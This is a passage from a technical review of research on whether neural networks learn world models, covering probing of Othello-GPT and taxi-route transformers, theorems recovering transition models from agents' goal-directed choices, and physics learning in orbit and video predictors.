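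Three further conditions rule out cases that meet the definition for uninteresting reasons. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could extract the same facts directly from the input. While the ball is in view, for example, a linear function of the frame gives its cell, so finding the cell in the network's activity doesn't show that the network learned a world model. Even counts of which words occur near which others give a rough linear map of geography, so a probe that finds the locations of cities in a language model may be recovering information that was already in the data.

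A series of observations can even reveal a hidden state. If the ball was last seen in cell x, and in cell y one frame earlier, two steps later it is in cell x + 2(x − y), or 3x − 2y. This is a linear function of two old frames, so a linear probe applied only at that moment would do just as well on the stored frames as on the network's activity. Li and colleagues cite a more general 1980 result by Floris Takens. For a smoothly changing system with n variables, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct the system's state, up to a smooth distortion.

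A world model is *emergent* if no equally simple function could read it from the output. The word doesn't mean here that the model appeared suddenly during training. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative will represent that distinction near its last layer, but this is a weak example because the output already gives the label. Radford and colleagues (2017) found a better one in a network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, where a single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased.

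A world model is *causal* if the output depends on it. Even an accurate floor plan in the activity is not causal if f₂ reads only other parts of the activity. In the strongest case, the model determines the whole output, which Li and colleagues expect only for small artificial tasks. More often, it determines one aspect of the output. When Radford and colleagues fixed their neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, the network wrote positive text. The neuron controlled the tone but did not determine which character came next.

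A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, copies of the same fact may exist in several layers and in the activity for earlier parts of the input. Editing one copy leaves the others in place, so the edit may fail even if the network uses the fact. In a network trained on the board game Othello, editing a single layer had some effect, but editing several had more.

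Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their conditions for a world model. Their vacuum cleaner could meet every condition without having a component that predicts where a left turn would take it. It might instead have a fixed response for each place on the floor plan, such as turning left by the sofa. A network built to predict the results of actions might also lack a world model in their sense.

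The same tools could test whether the robot predicts the results of its actions. A researcher would look for activity that represents the outcome of a turn the robot has not yet made, then edit that outcome without changing the robot's represented position. Suppose the robot is about to turn left towards its charging dock, and the edit makes the left turn appear to end at the top of the stairs. If the robot turns right instead, it was probably using a prediction to choose its turn. Such evidence would distinguish planning from a fixed response, and researchers have looked for it in game-playing agents.

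### Recovering a model from behaviour

The idea that good control requires a model goes back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem they summarized as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their proof supports a weaker claim, that under strong assumptions the best regulator always responds to the same situation in the same way. Even a regulator that does the same thing in every situation meets that condition.

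Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved something closer to the slogan. They define a world model as a list of transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state at every step and has at least two actions to choose from.

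The agent is goal-conditioned, meaning it receives a goal along with its observations, and it never acts at random. A goal consists of one or more alternative sequences of sub-goals, with each sub-goal due now, at the next step or eventually. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

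The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It needs a failure rate of at most δ, so its chance of achieving any goal up to depth n must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 54% of the time. Richens and colleagues show that the policy of any such agent then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

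|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n, so agents that succeed more often, or at longer goals, must contain more exact information. Rare events are an exception, because estimating zero for something that happens once in a thousand tries gives an absolute error of only 0.001. The agent may therefore never have learned that such an event can happen.

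The proof uses goals that work as bets. Suppose pressing a button in a certain room lights a lamp with probability 0.7. The agent has to go to the room and press the button ten times, returning after each press if necessary. To achieve the goal, the lamp must light at most k times if the agent's first action is A, or more than k times if its first action is B. This goal has a depth of 21, with one sub-goal for the first action and two for each press. There is no deadline, so the agent can always get back to the room, and its chance of winning depends only on the lamp.

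| k | Chance of at most k lights in 10 | Chance of more than k | Better opening action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | B |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | B |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | A |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | A |

The researcher starts with a low k and raises it until the agent switches from B to A. An optimal agent switches at k = 7, which it does only if the probability is between about 0.64 and 0.74. The researcher then estimates the probability as (k − ½)/10, or 0.65. An imperfect agent can switch at the wrong k, but only if its failure rate is high. At k = 7, the wrong opening wins 62% as often as the right one, so an agent that chose it would have a failure rate of at least 0.38.

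For an optimal agent, the formula limits the error to 0.145 with ten presses and 0.046 with a hundred. The researcher needs to see only the agent's first action for each k, not the lamp or the agent's internal activity. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition model.

### Why some agents escape the theorem

Agents that pursue only immediate goals need much less information. Suppose the goal is to light a lamp on the next step, and the agent presses the left of two buttons. An optimal agent would do this if the left button had a 0.7 chance of lighting the lamp and the right button 0.2, or if the chances were 0.95 and 0.9. Its choice shows that the left button is at least as good as the right one, but places no limit on either probability. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can find such a limit from the choices of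 an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals. The ten-press bets reveal more because they compare a button's probability with a number the researcher chooses, instead of with another button's probability.

An agent with only one task also needs relatively little information about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers agents that maximize a single reward over time. In an environment with n states and m actions, the optimal policy contains n log m bits of information about the environment. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, the amount needed to specify one action for each state. The full transition model has 1,900 independent probabilities. Excellent performance at a single task is therefore weak evidence for a detailed world model, and the theorem supports a stronger conclusion because it concerns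 agents that can achieve a range of goals.

### Information, format and use

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. If someone copied a perfect planner's choices into a lookup table with an entry for every goal and every possible history, the table would pass all the tests, and the betting procedure would recover the lamp's probability from it. But that information would lie only in the pattern of A's and B's across the values of k. No entry would stand for the probability, and nothing in the table would predict what the lamp will do.

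A table like this would be impossibly large for any rich environment, so a practical agent has to compress it. Storing the probability once and computing each choice from it would be an efficient way to do that. This is a reasonable argument for expecting a very general agent to have an explicit model, but it depends on limited memory and the pressures of training, which are not part of the theorem.

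The experiments also leave open whether a model-free agent has a world model. Richens and colleagues tested their procedure in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell as the agents improved. On the longest goals, it was about 0.16 after 500 steps of experience and about 0.03 after 10,000. These agents chose their actions by planning with a transition model they had learned from experience, so the results show that an outsider can recover such a model without looking at it.

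The theorem also doesn't show whether an agent's model is modal or amodal. It assumes that the agent sees the full state, but a camera image can serve as the state, as it did for Mel's robot, if each image and command determine the probabilities of the next image. An agent that predicted images and an agent that predicted joint angles could then make the same choices. The procedure is also hard to apply to images, because it goes through the transitions one at a time and a grid of 64 by 64 black-or-white pixels has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible states.

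Evidence from inside the network is better for establishing both the format of a world model and whether the network uses it. Researchers can edit the world a network represents and see whether it responds sensibly. Richens and colleagues worry that using a sensible response as proof of a model risks circular reasoning, because a network that responds this way is already behaving as if it had a causal model. The problem is less serious than it would be if researchers assumed the sensible response, because they observe it in the experiment, and many networks could fail to produce it.

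### When part of the world is hidden

Amodal models matter most when something is out of sight, and the original theorem doesn't cover that case. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act partly at random, as long as the failure rate is below one half. At exactly one half, an agent could decide every bet by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing.

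The extension does not prove that capable agents track hidden states. After the opening action, the agent can win the bets by moving at random, because with no deadline it will eventually press the button often enough. It never has to know which state it is in, and it may achieve a goal without any sign that it has. It only needs to work out which outcome is more likely. Cifuentes adds that the result fails if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the hidden states. If every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal at such goals while knowing nothing about the underlying world.

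Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, addresses memory more directly. Here the agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions, and it has to do well on average rather than on every goal. If two histories end in the same observation but call for different bets, an agent that bets well must distinguish them in memory, at least when the odds clearly differ.

In the hidden-ball example, the result depends on which bets the agent can make. If it bets only on when the ball will reappear, the countdown described earlier is enough. If it can also bet on where the ball would be if someone lifted the screen, its memory must distinguish between balls that are in different cells but due to reappear at the same time. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations its goals never test.

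An agent could bet perfectly on the outcome of each action and still not know what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose two buttons each light the lamp half the time. One hidden coin might control both buttons, or each might have its own coin. If the left button fails, the right one would also have failed in the first case, but would have had an even chance of working in the second. Each button's probability is the same in both cases, so the agent can't use the probabilities to tell which case it is in. Planning needs only the probabilities, since it compares actions before taking any of them.

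In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) studied agents that aren't told which of several environments they are in. For example, two buildings might have identical lobbies, with the exit on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must arrive in the lobby with different memories, and the paper calculates how different they must be. If a wrong turn loses the agent 1 point, the agent always reaches the lobby, later rewards count for 0.9 of their value, and its total score is within 0.09 of the best, then someone who saw only its memory could name the building at least 90% of the time.

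A memory that held only "turn left" would pass. Yamin and colleagues therefore add the condition that the memory must support accurate values for a set of extra goals. The effects of actions can then also be decoded. But each value is an average over what happens immediately after an action, so the condition comes close to assuming that the memory already contains the predictions.

### Certifying one transition at a time

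No real agent is good at everything, and *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this limits the original theorem. Richens and colleagues had pointed out that even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. But the 2026 paper showed that an imperfect agent that chooses by the current state and the goal alone can't keep its failure rate below any fixed limit short of total failure for goals of every length, because small flaws compound. For example, an agent that is 90% as good as possible at one step would be less than 10% as good as possible at a goal that repeats the step 22 times.

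Lu and colleagues therefore certify single transitions. They use goals whose best chance of success depends on one probability only, and offer slightly different bets. In the lamp example, the agent chooses between exactly r lights in ten presses and exactly r + 1. Seven lights have a chance of 0.267, compared with 0.200 for six and 0.233 for eight, so an optimal agent prefers seven to either neighbour. Those two choices confine the probability to between 7/11 and 8/11. The estimate is 7.5/11, or 0.68, and the error can't exceed 1/22, about 0.045. The earlier formula allowed 0.145 for the same number of presses. For an imperfect agent with a failure rate below one half, the limit is

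|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

where n is the number of presses.

The more precise procedure issues a certificate only if the true probability lies in the range that the agent's choices imply. The person running it must already know that probability, perhaps from a simulator or logged data, so the procedure can be used to audit the agent but not to discover how the world works. Without such a check, an agent's behaviour can mislead an observer who assumes that the agent is competent. When an agent does badly at a set of goals, Lu and colleagues can construct a false environment in which the same behaviour would count as good, and the observer might mistake that environment for the real one.

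They also tried the certificates in a maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. With a pen and a piece of paper at transitions that had failed certification, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. As in the earlier experiments, the agent planned its route with an explicit model that was accurate in some places and poor in others. The test shows that certificates can identify the accurate places, which would help anyone decide where to trust an agent.

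### Brooks and the world as its own model

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. By their summary, Brooks proposed in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from an agent repeatedly sensing and acting, without the agent ever learning an explicit representation. They grant that the success of model-free agents has largely supported this, but conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents.

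The two sides disagree less than that conclusion suggests. Brooks objected to explicit representation, and the theorem shows only that information about the world is implicit in the policy. A set of reflexes that worked for a wide enough range of goals would satisfy the theorem, and Brooks might accept it too. The theorem does rule out an agent that handles all those goals with a policy that contains no detailed information about what actions do.

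The bets also prevent the agent from using the world as its own model, which is what Brooks relied on. The agent must commit with its first action, before it has pressed the button, so it can't use the lamp to decide. If the goal were only to get the lamp lit, it could keep pressing and watching, and would have no use for the number 0.7. Brooks's approach works when looking is easy and mistakes can be undone, but it fails when the agent must commit before the evidence arrives, as a driver does when pulling out to overtake. Richens and colleagues suggest that the risk of death may have put animals in the same position.

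## Do networks trained to predict sequences recover the state behind them?

Board games and street maps are convenient for these tests because a network can learn from lists of moves or turns alone, while the researcher knows the true position after each one. The position is the state, and the moves or turns are the observations from which the network may or may not recover it.

### A board learned from lists of moves

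In Othello, two players, Black and White, place discs on a 64-square board whose four centre squares start occupied. Each new disc must trap opposing discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs flip to that colour. A disc can flip many times during a game, so the list of moves doesn't directly show its current colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, and the network received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. It was trained only to predict the next move, not to win. One version learned from about 140,000 real games and another from more than 20 million games of random legal moves. The version trained on random games predicted legal moves more than 99% of the time.

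The team then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Two-layer probes, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, the team edited its activity until the probes' output for a square changed to a different colour. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no legal game could reach that board.

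Othello-GPT's internal board has a simpler format than the first probes suggested. The network predicts moves for both players in turn under the same rules, so the relevant fact about a disc is whether it belongs to the player about to move. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead. With these labels, linear probes were more than 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer onwards. Adding or subtracting the directions the probes found could flip a disc on the internal board, which changed the network's predictions.

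Whether a linear probe can read the board depends on how the discs are labelled. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × t = +1. A network that stores m and t separately has all the information about colour, but a linear probe can't read colour from them, because no weighted sum of m and t equals their product. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, labelled discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, and found that linear probes' accuracy rose from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% by the sixth. Linear probes succeeded even on a version of the network with only one layer.

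*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. When trained on all the random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When trained on all the championship games, models that started from scratch did so 3.6% to 5.7% of the time. Predicting two moves in a row was harder, with error rates of about 3% to 6% on random games and 22% to 28% on championship games.

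Yuan and Søgaard looked for a mapping that lined up one network's activity with another's, rather than probing for the board, and found similarities of up to 97%. This seems to be weaker evidence of a world model than the earlier probes, though they consider it stronger. Two networks' activity can evidently be this similar before either has learned the game. The 97% was for the models Bart and Mistral after training on only 20,000 random games, when about a third of each model's moves were still illegal.

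### Floors and ceilings for probe scores

These probe scores also need a baseline. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how much of the Othello board a decoder could predict without computing any flips. This baseline, called the floor, used facts such as whether a square had been played, by which player and how long ago, but not the network's activity. Garg compared the floor with new probes on the released version of Othello-GPT, using 1,000 random games.

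| Labels for each square | Floor, without flips | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The linear probe for colours does worse than a record of who played where, so its accuracy is no evidence of a world model. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" does far better than the record. Since the moves fully determine the board, a perfect score is possible, and Garg calculates how much of the gap between the floor and that score a probe closes:

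share of the gap = (probe − floor) / (1 − floor)

This gives 92% for the linear probe with "mine" and "theirs", and 45% for the non-linear probe with colours. In another test, Garg gave linear probes both the record and the network's activity. Adding the activity left accuracy for colours at 0.77 but raised accuracy for "mine" and "theirs" from 0.81 to 0.99. The network therefore computes the effects of flips.

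The floor depends on what the researcher lets the decoder do. A decoder that guessed likely flips would raise the floor and reduce the probe's share of the gap. Garg also trained the probes on fewer positions than the original studies did, which probably lowered the probes' scores.

Simple baselines also change how some other well-known probe results should be interpreted. For places around the world, the spelling of a name alone predicts coordinates with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.61, while published probes on Llama 2 reached 0.88 to 0.91. But for places in New York City, spelling gives 0.33, while the published probes scored 0.22 on the smaller model and 0.36 on the larger. The New York probe scores could come from an internal map of the city or from clues such as the name of a borough. Probes that read a user's age or gender from a chat model did no better than word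 counts, because the conversations had been written to reveal those facts.

The best possible score, or ceiling, can also be well below 1 when the input doesn't determine the answer. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, then tested them on noisier data. The probe's score for one hidden quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the noisier data were less informative. The probe still recovered about four-fifths of the available gap, so the networks were extracting about the same share of the information that remained.

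### A board or a collection of local rules?

Even when the board can be read from a network, the network might compute it with one general procedure for flipping discs in any direction, or with thousands of rules that each cover a few squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2024 analysis by Lin and others that supports the second possibility. One neuron in that analysis follows the rule that if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are "theirs". This is a good guess but not a rule of Othello. If the opponent already owned C4, the new disc could flip B4 but would not change D4.

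Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in what they call layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activation.

They then switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern, such as a diagonal line that makes a particular square legal. Outside the centre of the board, the network's probability for that square fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, compared with 8% when the square was legal because of a different line. The rules affect the predictions, but the network usually kept a substantial probability on the move, so other components must help.

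In both readings, the network represents the board. The trees' rules test conditions such as whether a square is empty, mine or theirs, so they describe board positions. Earlier layers seem to compute the board, and layers 5 and 6 seem to turn it into legal moves. Singh and colleagues also removed the directions that their board probe used from the activity after layer 5, then trained a new linear probe. Its accuracy was 33%, no better than chance, compared with 99.4% before the removal. The network therefore appears to have only one linear copy of the board at that layer.

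Unfamiliar positions could distinguish the two readings, because a general flipping procedure should work on any board, while local rules should fail where their patterns were rare in training. Either could maintain an amodal model, but that wouldn't show planning. Othello-GPT updates its board for moves already in the list, and these experiments don't test whether it works out the board after a move that hasn't been played.

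### Do different routes to the same place have the same future?

Checking whether a network predicts legal next moves is a weak test of whether it has the right state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a version of Connect Four that has 7 columns and 1,000 rows, where play continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns take so long to fill.

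Vafa and colleagues use two tests that check predictions further ahead. They count a network as accepting a continuation if it gives each step a probability above 1%. The compression test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether, when two sequences lead to different states, the network accepts some continuations after one but not the other.

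They applied both to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each route was an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with altered distances, and a third from random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
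|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. But when random legal turns replaced 1% of its choices, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 74% of the time when detours replaced three-quarters of its turns. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from this network's routes, the map included impossible streets that would need flyovers above the others.

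They found a similar contrast between the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well on both tests and played nearly perfect games despite forced detours. The one trained on championship games failed to group together most openings that led to the same board, and detours immediately led it into illegal moves. Skilled players and efficient drivers reach only a small part of the possible states, so a network can predict what they do well without learning the rest.

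### Losing the place on a good map

A failed compression test shows that a network's behaviour depends on something besides the true state. It can't show whether the network has an inaccurate map, or has an accurate map but sometimes gets its position on it wrong. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) looked inside the network trained on random walks and found a surprisingly accurate map.

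At one layer, they could read the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections they tested. They also edited the activity to move the taxi's represented position to another intersection, one turn from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that leads to the destination from the new intersection. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it chose it in 8% of trials with edits for random intersections. The activity also contained information about the streets. Given the network's activity and a legal turn, a linear probe identified the next intersection 89% of the time, even at intersections left out of the probe's training.

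The network made an illegal move on 8.5% of the test rides, mostly because it mixed up its representations of different intersections. It represents about 4,500 intersections as directions in a space where about 240 dimensions hold most of the variation, so the directions overlap. When a long ride is still far from its destination, the signal for the true intersection weakens and a different one can become more active. The network may then produce a turn that is legal at that other intersection but impossible where the taxi is. Training rides typically started 9 moves from the destination, but half of the test rides started more than 32 moves away.

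Beckmann and colleagues also inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, a probe read the correct shared intersection from the network's activity after both routes. The failures arose later, as the continuations took the network into long, unfamiliar rides. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their explanation, though 0.69 is far from a perfect score.

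Vafa and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They added random errors to true routes, at the same rate as the network's own errors, and reconstructed a much tidier map from these than from the network's routes. They concluded that the network didn't simply have the right map and make occasional mistakes. But a network that loses track of its position makes different errors from random ones, since its next turns may all fit the wrong corner. Their control therefore doesn't rule out that the network has a good map but tracks its position poorly.

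Their verdict does hold for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could read only 13% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy in the network trained on shortest routes, and 17% in the one trained with altered distances. This measure is stricter than the average accuracy in the table, which busy intersections can dominate. A probe for the next intersection was right 24% of the time in the first network and 12% in the second. The training data made a much bigger difference than the size of the network.

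Even the network with the good map doesn't seem to use it to plan. It has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pattern of activity that gives the direction of the destination. The network's representation of the intersection makes legal turns more likely, and the compass makes those that lead towards the goal more likely. Choosing turns this way doesn't require comparing routes. When the researchers removed the compass, turns remained legal but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations.

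### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Another test is what a network learns easily after its original training. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a network organized around the true state should generalize well when learning a new function of that state from a few examples. They tested this by fine-tuning networks (training them further on a new task).

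Vafa and colleagues' main example was a transformer trained on 10 million simulated series of planetary positions. It predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the planets' masses and their positions and velocities relative to the sun. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small data sets, each with a different simple function of this state as the target. It often gave different answers for similar states, and it also often gave similar answers when the states differed.

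The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law says that this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. When fine-tuned on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none resembling Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). For a comparison model that received the true state, the search found the correct law every time.

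The network can predict orbits without representing force because an orbit is a regular curve, as Kepler found before Newton explained it. It apparently didn't add force as a hidden variable, which is the further step Gärdenfors described. It may still represent positions and velocities, which would be enough for an amodal model. Fine-tuning can't show that a particular variable is absent, because it only tests which functions a network learns readily.

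Force is also a difficult target for this network. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun, so the positions contain little information about it. The comparison model received the masses directly. When predictions are poor, a search for formulas is also likely to return a different formula for each sample. The result for our own solar system is harder to attribute to these problems, because the network had a sample of the true forces from which it could learn how they differ between planets.

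The same study tested networks trained on Othello. Vafa and colleagues gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the networks to predict the labels from a small sample, and checked whether they gave the same label to different lists of moves that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a trained transformer scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71. The trained transformer was worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 against the untrained one's 0.84. The trained networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves. When the team fine-tuned Mamba, a network of a different design, to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

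This could be consistent with a linear probe reading the board almost perfectly. A probe can pick out a faint signal if it has enough labelled examples, while fine-tuning on a few examples tends to use whatever is most prominent. A network could therefore contain the whole board and still have the set of legal moves as its most prominent feature. Similarly, for 91% of intersections in the taxi network, the direction that represents the intersection is closest to the average for intersections with the same legal turns. This grouping also makes the network more reliable, because confusing two intersections does no immediate harm if the same turns are legal at both. In one training run, the network seemed to learn these groups first and to distinguish the individual intersections later.

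### Language models as simulators of text worlds

The networks discussed so far were trained to predict moves, and any model of the state was a by-product. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models directly to predict what happens after an action. They used five text-based environments, including ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks, and WebShop, where it searches for a product and buys it. The training data came mostly from GPT-4o acting in these environments. Each of the four multi-step environments had about 40,000 or 70,000 recorded episodes.

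After this training, a model with seven billion parameters predicted the next response word for word 99.9% of the time in ALFWorld and 98.6% in SciWorld, where agents carry out science experiments. Its accuracy was 79% in WebShop and 71% in TextWorld, a set of text adventures where several wordings can describe the same result. Without this training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 77% in ALFWorld and 57% in WebShop after seeing three examples.

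If each step of a rollout is right 98.6% of the time and errors are independent, a 30-step rollout has a 66% chance of containing no error. To see whether such errors matter, the team let agents complete tasks inside the trained model and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by the agents' usual success rate in the real environment. The ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.67 in WebShop, so rollouts in the first three were usually accurate enough to last a whole task.

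WebShop is harder because the model has to invent search results for a large catalogue. With GPT-4o as the agent, the ratio was 0.56, but it rose to nearly 1 when the rollout started from real search results. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the model also received a full description of the starting state, including details hidden from the agent, such as the contents of a closed drawer. Its consistency there shows that it can keep a known state up to date, which is easier than inferring a hidden one. The study didn't examine the model's internal activity, so the format in which it represents the state remains unknown.

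As with taxi routes, the variety of the training data mattered. A simulator trained on 4,000 SciWorld episodes from GPT-4o worked poorly for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which took actions that GPT-4o rarely tried. Training on the same number of episodes from four different agents raised the ratio from 0.49 to 0.81.

In SciWorld, an agent trained on 1,000 successes from the simulator did as well as one trained on 1,000 real ones. Agents that first learned to predict the environment's responses also performed better after reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for reward).

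In the use closest to planning, an agent shopping in WebShop bought a product only if the simulator predicted that the purchase would succeed. A purchase there ends the task and can't be undone. With up to two checks per task, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29% to 32%, GPT-4 Turbo's from 18% to 33%, and GPT-5's from 51% to 53%. More checks didn't always help, and GPT-4 Turbo's rate fell back to 26% with up to 50. Long rollouts drift most in WebShop, but checking still improved results, probably because each check needs only one prediction, made from a history of real pages.

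## What do models that predict video learn about objects and physics?

Video generators are the clearest modal models in wide use because, unlike networks that predict moves or text, they have to produce every visible detail of a scene. A video generator receives a few frames, or a picture and a text prompt, and predicts more frames. Mel's grid of pixels worked similarly on a far smaller scale.

*Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents video generation as a direct route to world models, partly because people learn about their surroundings mainly through vision. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, are more sceptical, arguing that generative models sample from the patterns in their training data and don't work out how the world will change. They also checked 163 papers that built world models of various designs, and found that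 only 6 offered a way to look up an object's state or a physical parameter while the model runs. With the others, a planner that needs to know where a cup is might have to find it in the generated picture.

### How a generator predicts frames

Most current generators work on a compressed version of the video. An encoder turns the frames into a smaller grid of numbers, and a decoder turns such a grid back into frames. The generator itself learns to remove noise from the grid. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, use a common training method called flow matching, which mixes the grid for the correct future frames with random noise:

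z_σ = (1 − σ) z₀ + σ ε

Here z₀ is the correct grid, ε is the noise, and σ sets the amount of noise. The network receives the mixture, σ and the frames it has to continue, and it must output ε − z₀. Suppose one number in the grid should be 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and σ is 0.5. The mixture is then 0.2 and the correct output is −1.2. Subtracting σ times the output from the mixture gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, the correct value. To make a new video, the generator starts from pure noise and removes it in one or more steps.

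Training penalizes the squared error of the output, with no separate term for position, speed or mass. Wherever the inputs determine the future, a perfect network would follow the true dynamics, but an imperfect network can get a low error in other ways. A ball with a radius of 5 pixels covers about 79 of the 16,384 pixels in a 128×128 frame, so drawing it in entirely the wrong place spoils only about 1% of the picture. Getting small or rare physical effects wrong adds even less to the error. A text prompt can also reveal the outcome. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall because the network has captured the scene's dynamics, or simply because the prompt mentions a fall.

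Many video generators have no input for actions. Genie, from Google DeepMind, learns one from unlabelled video. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), it learns a code for the change between frames, then uses that code and the current frame's latent representation to predict the next one. The codes needn't match any physical action, but their effects are consistent enough for a user to steer the scene.

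### Moving balls inside and outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether generators can learn simple mechanics from video alone. They simulated a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball thrown sideways and falling. They trained generators of several sizes on 30,000 to 3 million of these videos, building everything from scratch except a ready-made encoder. Each generator was given three frames of a 32-frame video, enough to determine a ball's speed, and had to produce the rest.

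The generators were almost perfect inside the training range. A large model trained on 3 million videos of constant motion had a speed error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the measuring method gives on the true videos. For speeds and sizes outside the range, its error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 there as the number of training videos rose from 30,000 to 3 million.

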